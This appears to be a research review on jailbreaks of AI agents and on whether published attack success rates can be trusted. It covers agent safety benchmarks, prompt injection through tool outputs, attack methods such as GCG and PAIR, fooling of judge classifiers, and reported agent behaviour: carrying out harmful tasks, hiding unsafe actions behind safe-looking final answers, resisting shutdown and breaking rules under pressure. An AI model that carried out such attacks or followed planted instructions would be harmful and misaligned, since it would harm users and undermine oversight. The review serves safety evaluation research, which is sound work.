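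The samples were also small. The final-answer percentages are all consistent with a set of 52 tasks, which would mean six unsafe answers for TRACE (11.54%) and seven without an attack (13.46%). For AgenticRed, the rise in unsafe planning from 26.00% to 35.14% would fit 13 unsafe plans out of 50 and then 13 out of 37. If so, the number of unsafe plans stayed the same, and only the number of plans scored fell.

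Finally, the gap between answers and actions may partly come from the set-up. By default, Qwen chose the tools even when Llama wrote the final answer. If these tests used that default, some of the gap is a difference between the two models, and a single model doing both jobs might be more consistent.

### Do these results apply to frontier models?

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to far larger models. Results often differed even between the two small models tested, which have four and eight billion parameters. A defence called PARDEN raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful prompts from 3.67% to 44.33% on Qwen but made no difference on Llama. Another defence, Self-Reminder, made Llama refuse 22.0% of harmless prompts and Qwen 4.8%. If results carry over this badly between two small models, we can't use them to choose a defence for a far larger one.

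The main claim seems more likely to hold, because it doesn't depend on a model's size. A check on the final message comes too late to undo a payment, whichever model made it. Cartagena and Teixeira also found much the same mismatch between words and actions in six frontier models, although they too used simulated tools.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) tests 20 models on risky situations in general, not specifically jailbreaks. Frontier models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time when they had a safe way to do what the user wanted, and 27% to 40% of the time when they didn't. A frontier model's overall rate of unsafe actions would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

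The hidden failures might be either more or less common in larger models. A more capable model might recognise and drop more harmful plans, but it would also be better at carrying out the ones it kept. The experiment is more directly relevant to agents that run on small models to save money, which Mia and colleagues expect to become common.

Real products may also have protections that the experiment left out. Mia and colleagues tested defences around the model's input and output, but not systems that check each tool call against a list of permissions. Cartagena and Teixeira tested such checks and found that they reduced leaks of private information in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A frontier agent could therefore often attempt unsafe actions and still do little damage, provided good permissions cover the tools it uses.

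## What has been measured about jailbreaks of agents, and what has not?

Researchers have often tested whether an agent accepts a plainly harmful task, and whether an outsider can divert it by planting text. They have seldom tested agents against jailbreaks in the strict sense, where a user tries to get past a refusal so that the agent will act. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found 40 agent safety benchmarks from 2023 to March 2026. In only four does the danger come mainly from the user's request.

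### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (2024) seems to be the most widely used of those four. It has 110 harmful tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and variations bring the total to 440. To finish a task, the agent has to use two to eight of 104 synthetic tools, which imitate real services, in a sensible order. *AgentHarm* keeps 30% of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them.

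A language model scores the agent on whether it carries out the task, using criteria that people wrote for each task. Scoring the work itself matters because a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing but also make it less coherent, so that it attempts the task and does it badly.

According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of the harmful tasks without any jailbreak. A universal jailbreak template, one text that fits any request, raised this to 73% and cut refusals from 49% to 14%. Refusals fell by 35 percentage points while completed tasks rose by only 18 to 25, so counting only refusals would have exaggerated the template's effect. The completion rate without a jailbreak is more worrying, because attackers who succeed about half the time by simply asking have little need for one.

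Most newer models carry out far fewer harmful tasks when asked plainly. Li and colleagues gave 50 of the public tasks to eleven models from 2025 and 2026, apparently without a jailbreak. Ten of the models completed between 4% and 20% of the tasks, with GPT-5.4 at 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 6%. Grok 4.20 completed 74%.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. A rate of 4% is two of the 50 tasks, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 13%. The public tasks have been online since 2024, so developers may have trained on them, and the scoring may not match that of the original experiments. GPT-5.4 also graded every model, including itself. Even so, the fall from about half to a fifth or less on nearly every model is probably mostly real.

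These agents may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The Llama agent that Mia and colleagues tested also seldom helped with plain harmful prompts, but it often complied when jailbroken. Running AgentHarm's template and some newer attacks on the 2026 models would show whether they do the same.

### Agent-SafetyBench and AgentDojo

Agent-SafetyBench is much larger, with 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. None of the 16 agents in the original study scored above 60% for safety, and the average for safe behaviour was 30.4%. These scores aren't success rates for jailbreaks, because an agent can fail the test without anyone attacking it. The benchmark's ten types of error include calling a tool with incomplete information and ignoring an implicit risk, so an agent can fail by guessing a missing account number for an honest customer.

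AgentDojo tests prompt injection with 97 ordinary tasks in email, banking, travel and office work, and 629 security cases in which tools return text containing an attacker's instructions. Fixed rules check the state of the simulated accounts afterwards, so no language model has to judge whether the attack worked.

AgentDojo also measures whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. The best agent in the original study, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 78% of the tasks without an attack. GPT-4o finished 69% without an attack and 50% under attack. Attacks can therefore harm the user even when they fail to achieve the attacker's goal.

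Mia and colleagues, with their narrow definition, would probably not count many of these cases as jailbreaks.

### Safety early and late in a session

Most agent benchmarks put the dangerous request first in a fresh session, although people often give an agent many tasks in a row. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested whether the request's position in the session matters. They wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account and an email manager. Before each request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools, for example checking a balance. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the full record of the session and judged whether the agent had done or intended something harmful.

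The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each agent handled safely, averaged over three runs.

| Model | No earlier tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
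| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

All seven models became safer after doing ordinary tasks, and a single task was enough to make the smaller Llama much safer. This is surprising because the tasks had nothing to do with safety and the agent simply complied with them.

To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. The larger Llama became even safer, reaching 86%, when they kept the user's requests but replaced the agent's replies with stock phrases of agreement. When they instead kept the replies and replaced the requests with random text, it stayed at 26%. They conclude that ordinary requests cause most of the effect, perhaps by getting the model to behave more like an agent.

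That explanation doesn't fit all their results. Empty turns took the same Llama from 24% to 57%, so the mere presence of earlier turns seems to matter too. But Qwen3-30B fell from 60% to 50% after empty turns, and random requests improved Qwen3.5-9B more than real ones did.

Sun and colleagues recommend that developers have an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it receives any risky request. After these tasks, safety rose by an average of 23 percentage points on AgentHarm and 8 on Agent-SafetyBench. The advice is easy to follow and might well help with the models tested. Leading commercial models may gain less, since the safest model in the test improved least.

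The harmful requests were also plain, with no jailbreak added. Nobody has shown that a warm-up still makes agents safer when the request includes a jailbreak, and in multi-turn attacks, harmless early turns make models more likely to comply. The experiment does show that the usual way of testing evaluates these seven agents when they are least safe.

### Are agents easier to jailbreak than the models inside them?

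Shahriar and colleagues write that putting a model inside an agent makes it significantly more vulnerable, and they cite three studies from 2025. In one of these, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused fewer malicious requests as they turned it into a web agent. This supports the narrower claim that agents refuse plain malicious requests less often. A jailbreak might still work no better on an agent than on the model alone.

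To separate the two claims, a study must test the same model in four conditions, with and without tools and, in each case, with and without the jailbreak. AgentHarm's results for GPT-4o cover the two conditions with tools. Gupta and Saha used matched prompts and found that models often act on requests they refuse in text. Their prompts cover three of the four conditions, because they include an adversarial framing with tools but not in text alone. We therefore can't tell whether the framing was more effective because the model had tools.

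Other evidence is consistent with this but not conclusive. In the literature Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, about two in five attacks either carry over from the underlying model unchanged or become stronger in an agent. They also report that models often refuse to help with hacking when asked directly but do the same work inside an agent built for it. Adding agents may weaken refusals further. In one study Li and colleagues describe, the attack success rate on a set of risky coding tasks rose from 62.5% with one agent to 83.7% with several agents under a central coordinator.

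Many agents seem to have refused less often than the models inside them. The difference varies with the model and the surrounding software, and the AgentHarm scores from 2026 suggest that developers have reduced it. The stronger claim about jailbreaks is plausible, but much less evidence supports it.

### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Li and colleagues ran tests or collected results for twelve models on four benchmarks and say that the benchmarks' safety rankings agree no better than chance. Besides AgentHarm and AgentDojo, they used InjecAgent, another test of prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench, in which no one attacks the agent but it is under pressure to break rules to meet a target. A higher percentage means a less safe model.

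| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 55% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 12% | 89% | 0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
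| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

They summarise the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Each benchmark ranks the models, and $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks. With $m$ benchmarks, $n$ models and no ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

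For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues get W = 0.10 (p = 0.94).

Some disagreement between the tests is expected. A model that reliably refuses criminals' requests can still follow planted instructions, so accurate tests of the two risks can rank it differently. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same kind of risk, and InjecAgent can hardly rank these models because ten of the twelve scored zero.

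A more serious problem is that the AgentDojo column appears to be reversed. It shows GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro following every planted instruction, although none of them followed any on InjecAgent. A 100% success rate for the attacker would be remarkable, because even an agent that always tried to follow planted instructions would sometimes fail to complete the attacker's task. It is much more plausible that the three models resisted every attack. If the column actually shows the share of attacks that each agent resisted, these three models are the safest on AgentDojo, and Grok 4.20 is the least safe.

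Li and colleagues accept the scores as reported and explain them by saying that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They also point out that the rankings are much the same in AgentDojo's four main settings, but the rankings would match just as well if the scores for all four settings were inverted.

The headline result depends on which way the column runs. Reversing it and recalculating from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, raises W to about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01). The same calculation with the column as printed gives 0.19, which differs from the published value probably because Li and colleagues treated ties differently. Much of the agreement after the reversal comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be last on all four benchmarks. Until somebody checks the original data, this comparison is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict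 each other.

### Which parts of an agent do attacks target?

Mia and colleagues compiled attack tables that give the best available measure of how little jailbreak research concerns agents. They report 116 attacks in their text, but the tables have 124 entries. The table below groups these entries by the part of the system each attack targets.

| Target | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 73 | 59% |
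| Model's internals, settings or training | 28 | 23% |
| Planning and reasoning | 13 | 10% |
| Other agents | 6 | 5% |
| Tools | 2 | 2% |
| Memory | 1 | 1% |
| Guardrail | 1 | 1% |

The gap is wider than these labels suggest. Eleven of the 13 entries under planning and reasoning describe attacks on chat or reasoning models, not agents. One of the two entries under tools is AgentHarm, which is a benchmark. Judged by the system attacked, ten entries concern agents, or 8% of the total. The share rises to 10% if it includes two entries on robots controlled by a language model and one on customised applications.

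Defences are similarly one-sided, with only eight of the 64 in the tables mainly protecting an agent's memory, plans, tools or communication. All eight date from 2025 or 2026. Progent, for example, checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of what the agent may do. AttriGuard replays a step to see whether the agent would still make the same tool call without the outside text it just read. The other 56 defences either try to make the model refuse or filter its inputs and outputs.

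Mia and colleagues also include a table comparing their paper with seven earlier surveys, to show what is new in their own work. According to the table, none of the seven measures what happens inside an agent during a run. The criterion is strict, since discussing an agent's components doesn't count, and five of the surveys ran no controlled experiments, so they could hardly have met it. The table omits the survey by Li and colleagues, who did test agents. Li and colleagues have a similar table, in which theirs is the only survey with an empirical check.

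### Conditions that researchers rarely test

Few benchmarks give agents real tools, largely because testing with them takes longer. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues examined, 34 run in a simple sandbox, four use containers, which are sealed-off computing environments where an agent can use real software, and one uses live systems. ToolEmu, an early benchmark, has GPT-4 imitate the tools, so a test takes about 15 minutes instead of the eight hours a real sandbox would take. But human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it found to be realistic.

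For *SafeToolBench*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the applications, the functions, 1,200 risky instructions and the tool calls that would carry them out, with people checking each stage. The model under test then rates the danger of the planned calls before anything runs. This is worth measuring, but models that recognise a danger don't always avoid it. On SafePro, a set of 275 professional tasks, most models acted unsafely about half the time or more, even though they could often identify what was unsafe.

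Li and colleagues think that simulated tools make agents look safer than they are. They point to OpenAgentSafety, which uses real software and found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, while ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, reported a failure rate of 23.9%. This comparison is weak because the tasks differ and ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent. WASP, a test of web agents in realistic conditions, offers better support. Planted instructions partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task. A more capable agent could complete more of these attacks even if it were no more likely to follow planted instructions.

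There is also little research on long tasks. AgentHarm's tasks need eight tools at most, and the sessions in the warm-up study end after 21 tasks. AgentLAB is an exception. It has 644 cases of attacks that unfold over many steps, and its attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues found no benchmark that tracks how an agent's safety changes over extended use.

The two counts seem to disagree about memory. Mia and colleagues list only one attack on it, while Li and colleagues list seven benchmarks. The seven include attacks that corrupt a store of documents without necessarily breaking a safety policy, which would put them outside the narrower definition. All seven involve an attacker, but memory can also fail without one. When a session grows too long for the model to read at once, the software summarises the earlier part, and the summary may leave out an instruction,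 such as one to ask before acting. No benchmark tests this, although agents have taken destructive actions after losing instructions this way.

Nine benchmarks cover the risk from using several agents at once, more than cover any other risk. All nine use sandboxes and restricted tools, and only two had passed peer review by early 2026. In one of them, AgentLeak, checking only the agents' final output, and not the messages they sent each other, missed 41.7% of the privacy violations.

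Researchers have hardly studied jailbreaks of agents in languages other than English. AgentHarm is only in English, and Li and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically compares agents' safety across languages or cultures. An agent that reads foreign-language web pages and email may encounter harmful text in any of those languages.

Tests of defences often don't measure how much the defences hinder honest users. Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, and just one tests specifically for over-refusal.

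### Is the gap closing, or is it partly a matter of labels?

Some signs suggest that the gap is closing. In the tables by Mia and colleagues, agents were the target of two of the 48 entries from 2024, five of the 55 from 2025 and three of the 15 from 2026. The share rose from 4% to 20%, but three entries are too few to establish a trend. The growth in the number of benchmarks is better evidence, since there were only two in 2023. Many of the newer ones test whether agents resist being shut down or pursue aims of their own, which is valuable but isn't about jailbreaks.

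The objection about labels is stronger, because Mia and colleagues leave out injections that only divert an agent, and much of the research on attacking agents is about those. Their tables list ten to 13 attacks on agents or similar systems, whereas Shahriar and colleagues could trace the entry point in 74 papers on threats to agents. Thirteen benchmarks put the danger in the agent's surroundings, mostly as planted text, while in four it comes from the user. Most defences for agents also target injection. The 8% is therefore far too low as an estimate of the share of AI security research that deals with agents.

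But relabelling this work as jailbreak research would fill only part of the gap, because defences against outsiders often rely on the user being honest. CaMeL, one of the eight agent defences, works out what the agent should do from the user's request alone, so that text from a web page can't change the plan. This assumes the request can be trusted, so if the user is the attacker, CaMeL will protect a harmful plan from interference.

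## Can the reported success rates be trusted and compared?

A published attack success rate (ASR) is usually fairly accurate for its own experiment, and other researchers can often reproduce it under the same conditions. Rates from different papers are much harder to compare. An attack looks stronger if the researchers allow more tries per request, use a judge that labels more answers as harmful, or test a weaker version of the target model. Any one of these choices can change the rate by more than the gap between two competing attacks.

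### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. One paper could therefore correctly report 5% and another 92% for the same attack on the same model, because the first measures success per attempt and the second measures success within 50 attempts.

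The formula assumes that all requests are equally hard, which is rarely true. If an attack works 10% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest, the single-try rate is still 5%, but 50 tries raise it only to about 50%. We therefore can't convert one kind of rate into the other afterwards, so researchers have to report how the rate grows with the number of tries.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, complain that papers don't clearly separate the success rate for a single try from the rate for many tries. GCG, for example, typically prepares one prompt and tests it once, while PAIR keeps trying until a prompt works or it reaches its limit on attempts. The many-try rate is closer to the real risk if an attacker can retry without penalty, but a provider may notice and block a stream of very similar prompts.

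Attacks also differ in how much computation goes into each prompt. With its default settings, GCG runs the target model 256,000 times per request, with each run producing at most one token. PAIR needs about 60,000 runs, counting both the target and the model that writes the prompts. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG often succeeds with far fewer steps than its default, so a comparison at default settings overstates the computation it needs. They want researchers to compare either success rates at a fixed compute budget or the compute needed to reach a fixed success rate.

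Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then after 50 tries per request about 40% of requests will count as jailbroken even if the model never wrote anything harmful. Some attacks use as many as 10,000 tries per request.

### Chance

The same prompt doesn't always get the same result, because models normally choose each token partly at random. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 forbidden requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. Most prompts got the same score all ten times, but the scores for about a quarter varied by at least 0.75, including nearly one in five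 prompts that got both a 0 and a 1.

This is less serious than it sounds, because one unusual answer is enough to widen the range. A prompt that succeeds on only one try in ten would still cover the full range in about 65% of such experiments. Some of the variation may also come from the judge, which was also a language model. Over hundreds of requests, much of the randomness averages out. It matters more for claims about a single prompt or the worst a model might do, so Angell and colleagues report both the average and the highest of the ten scores.

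Many papers make the model always choose the most probable next token so that results are easier to repeat. Few products work that way, and a model that looks safe under this setting may still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in normal use.

Small sets of requests add sampling error, and some papers that Beyer and colleagues cite used only 40 or 50 requests. With two separate samples of 50 and success rates near 50%, two attacks would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before we could confidently rule out chance. Researchers can detect smaller differences by running both attacks on the same requests and comparing the results request by request. Few papers report confidence intervals for their success rates.

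### The same model in a different set-up

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B several times, with small changes to the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, the characters GCG could use, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these settings, yet the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the input.

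In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found larger differences. They gave models a secret key to protect and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo released months apart revealed the key in 4.63% and 16.11% of attempts. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have tested either version.

Evertz and colleagues also tested quantised models, which store their parameters with fewer bits to save memory. One distributor's 4-bit copy of CodeLlama-7B revealed the key 15% of the time, and another's revealed it 58% of the time. They conclude that very strong compression tends to make models more vulnerable, but one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 was the safest version of that model they tested. Protecting a key is a different task from refusing to help with a crime, so these differences may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks.

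### How wrong are the judges?

Souly and colleagues compared several automated graders with human scores and found that most of them overestimated how well jailbreaks worked. Keyword judges, which only look for stock refusal phrases, overestimated the most. The team's own grader, StrongREJECT, came closest to the human scores and did not differ substantially from them on any jailbreak method.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives error rates for automated judges on 100 answers that three experts had labelled. A keyword judge wrongly counted 53.2% of the harmless answers as successes, and a GPT-4 judge wrongly counted 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the harmful answers. These rates imply that the experts labelled 38 answers harmful, and that the keyword judge would have reported a success rate of 66% and the GPT-4 judge 36%.

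Language models can be inaccurate judges, however. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 answers with human labels. One was the HarmBench classifier, which its developers trained for this job. The other three were small general models that Gao prompted for a verdict. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of truly harmful answers that it catches. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that people labelled 270 of the answers, or 45%, as harmful.

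| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

So the choice of judge alone could move the reported rate from 3% to 53% on identical answers.

The three general models are much weaker than the judges used in most papers, and Gao didn't tune the instructions given to them. This may explain some of their low recall. The classifier also had an advantage, since the 596 answers come from the set its developers used to validate it. The table is therefore stronger evidence that researchers need to check their judge than that language models make bad judges.

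Gao also added harmless text around answers that the judges had correctly labelled as harmful. Putting a one-sentence refusal before the answer changed between 39% and 88% of the general models' verdicts, but almost none of the classifier's. Gao changed 21 of 30 classifier verdicts with a different attack, which used the classifier's internals to compute a short suffix for each answer. Two people checked 80 of the altered answers that had changed a judge's verdict, and all 80 still contained the harmful material.

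### Correcting for the judge's errors

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But this doesn't correct for low recall, and precision depends on how many of the answers are harmful to begin with. The classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless answers. If only 5% of the answers in another test were harmful, the reported success rate would be about 20%, and multiplying by the original precision of 0.835 would only lower it to 17%.

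A better correction uses the recall r and the share f of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, this gives the correct 5%. It works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that reported success rates can be trusted and compared. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT grader had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, the human labels agreed with the grader in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, but it also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, which supports the counts.) On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance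 on average.

But judges are wrong less than half the time in an ordinary test. The researchers labelled only answers that one judge had already scored as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. One of their attacks also made thousands of tries per request, which let false alarms accumulate. The study does show that an unchecked judge can be nearly useless on the doubtful cases, which often decide whether one attack beats another.

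Judge error matters most when it favours one side of a comparison. Beyer and colleagues had the HarmBench classifier and a StrongREJECT grader judge over five million answers, and the two differed by up to 25% on some attacks and up to 24% on some models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, found a gap of about 30% between two newer judges on two of the models it tested. With gaps this large, changing the judge could change which model looks safer.

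Errors by the automated judge don't always change a paper's conclusions. For *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 answers, including many borderline ones, and agreed with the judge on only 80%. Using the human labels instead would have moved each success rate by at most about seven points and left the paper's main rankings unchanged. The direction of the errors also varies. Gao's general models missed most of the harmful answers, while a human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that a judge often mistook refusals for compliance and seldom made the opposite error.

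### The jailbreak tax

A model can respond to a harmful request with an answer that is useless to a criminal. Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, so that they could check the answers the models gave once jailbroken.

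They did this in three ways: by instructing a model not to answer, by fine-tuning it on refusals, and by rewording mathematics problems so that they mentioned bombs or drug trafficking. Then they jailbroke the models with eight kinds of attack and checked whether the answers were correct. If B is the original model's accuracy and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is

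$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{B-J}{B}$$

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Under PAIR, its accuracy on the problems it answered fell by about 91%, to about 8%. Some of this loss may come from PAIR's rewriting, which can drop details that the question needs. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, largely preserved accuracy, and so did fine-tuning the refusals away.

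The good results from those two methods show that refusal training hadn't destroyed the model's knowledge. Some attacks get past the refusal but also make the model worse at the task. The loss of accuracy was no smaller in larger models, and it didn't reliably increase with harder problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already refused most of the reworded problems, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks tested.

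Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, so ranking attacks by success rate can be badly misleading about their usefulness. For example, an attack that gets an answer 99% of the time with a tax of 91% would produce about 9 correct answers for every 100 questions that the original model could answer correctly. An attack that gets an answer only 40% of the time, but with no tax, would produce about 40.

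Tests on mathematics probably overstate the jailbreak tax for some harms, because one wrong step ruins a calculation, while a phishing email with a clumsy sentence may still work. Nikolić and colleagues also note that AgentHarm found little loss of ability on agent tasks, though it tested only one jailbreak. But Souly and colleagues had already found that jailbreak prompts lower scores on a general knowledge test. Many attacks do seem to make models less capable, but we don't know by how much for the harms that matter most.

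### How common are these problems?

*Chasing Shadows*, by Evertz and colleagues, has the best count of pitfalls in research with language models. It covers all 72 papers that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024 and for which a language model was essential. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. About half of the papers (38) study the security or safety of language models themselves. The others use models for tasks such as finding bugs.

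| Pitfall | Present throughout | Partly or likely present | Papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact model version is unclear | 53 | 9 | 0 |
| Test data may have been in the training data | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Findings on some models are applied to others without testing | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| The input is too long and gets cut off | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| The prompt is unsuitable, or the same for every model | 13 | 10 | 5 |
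| A model learns patterns unrelated to the task | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Training data from the internet is unchecked | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Labels from a language model are unchecked | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| A model trains on text from other models | 10 | not given | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall. This doesn't make the results wrong, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid, but researchers mentioned the problem in only 15.7% of cases. Unchecked labels, which include unchecked judges, were relatively rare, and researchers acknowledged them in most of the affected papers. But 62 papers were at least partly unclear about which model version was used, and none discussed the problem. Researchers could usually fix this by adding one line with the version and date.

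The sample is small and ends in 2024. It also leaves out the AI conferences and the many preprints on jailbreaks, where practices may be better or worse.

Beyer and colleagues describe problems at every stage of a jailbreak test but don't count them. They point out that most automated attacks try to make the model begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, so a model that naturally begins its answers another way looks safer than it is. A defence can also look stronger than it is for this reason. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, also resists other attacks that aim for the same opening, but PAIR still works on it.

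The paper also presents arguments against its own position. Attacks are expensive to run, so requiring large tests would shut out poorly funded groups, and 50 requests are enough to show a very large effect. Judges have been improving, and language may be too ambiguous for any perfect rule. Other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly with flawed measures. Some of the effort might be better spent studying what happens inside models, since a capable model may learn to behave differently in tests.

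Small tests do seem adequate for detecting large effects. An attack that raises the success rate from 2% to 90% on 50 requests clearly has an effect, even if the judge is mediocre. But that reasoning doesn't extend to comparing a new attack that scores 88% with an older one that scores 81%. Small tests may also save each group effort without reducing the field's total effort, because later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection of requests.

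### Do published results reproduce?

Reported success rates can mostly be reproduced. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 attacks, and their success rates were very close to the published ones on average, but only because some were higher and others lower. Ignoring direction, the average difference was 5.7 percentage points, and six attacks differed by more than ten.

The procedure also favoured higher success rates, because the system made one more attempt to repair a rebuilt attack if it fell more than ten points short of its published rate, but not if it did too well. On six attacks with large shortfalls, these repairs reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, all 30 attacks would have averaged about 1.5 points below the published rates, which is still close.

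A paper's description is often not enough to rebuild its attack. The system rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. Having the code changed the success rate by about five percentage points for two of the simpler attacks and by nearly 49 for the most affected one. Papers tend to leave out details such as when to retry, and these evidently matter a lot.

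Reproducing a number also doesn't show that it measures the right thing. *Jailbreak Foundry* used each paper's own judge where it could, so a judge that overcounted successes in the original paper would probably overcount them again.

### Which comparisons are sound?

The safest comparison is between two attacks that the same researchers ran on the same requests and the same dated version of a model, with equal budgets and one judge. Even then, the gap in success rates should be large, and someone should read a sample of answers for each attack. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100, which would take a few hours. Researchers testing defences should also read sample answers, because a defence can change the style of a model's answers and so change the judge's error rate. For agents, researchers also have to score the same thing in each test, either the final answer or the whole run.

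Attacks from different papers can still be compared if the later paper re-runs the earlier attack under its own conditions. Copying the earlier figure into a new table gives a much weaker comparison, even if both papers used AdvBench and "GPT-4". A copied figure may be enough to distinguish an attack that almost never works from one that almost always does.

An attack's success rate on one model is also a poor guide to its success rate on another. When *Jailbreak Foundry* ran its 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, one attack succeeded 100% of the time on Qwen3-14B and never on GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate of the ten, about 9%, yet a different attack succeeded on it 82% of the time. A single robustness score therefore depends heavily on which attacks are tested.

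Published success rates are especially hard to compare across years. In *Jailbreak Foundry*'s table, the four attacks from 2023 have an average published rate of 64%, and the 18 from 2025 average 89%. This rise doesn't show that models have become easier to jailbreak, because most of the later results still come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the papers used different judges and numbers of tries. A new attack is also hard to publish unless its rate is high. Attacks may well have improved, but these averages can't show by how much.

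A falling rate can mislead in the same way. According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers have become stricter about what counts as a successful jailbreak, which would lower the rates in newer papers even if no model had changed.

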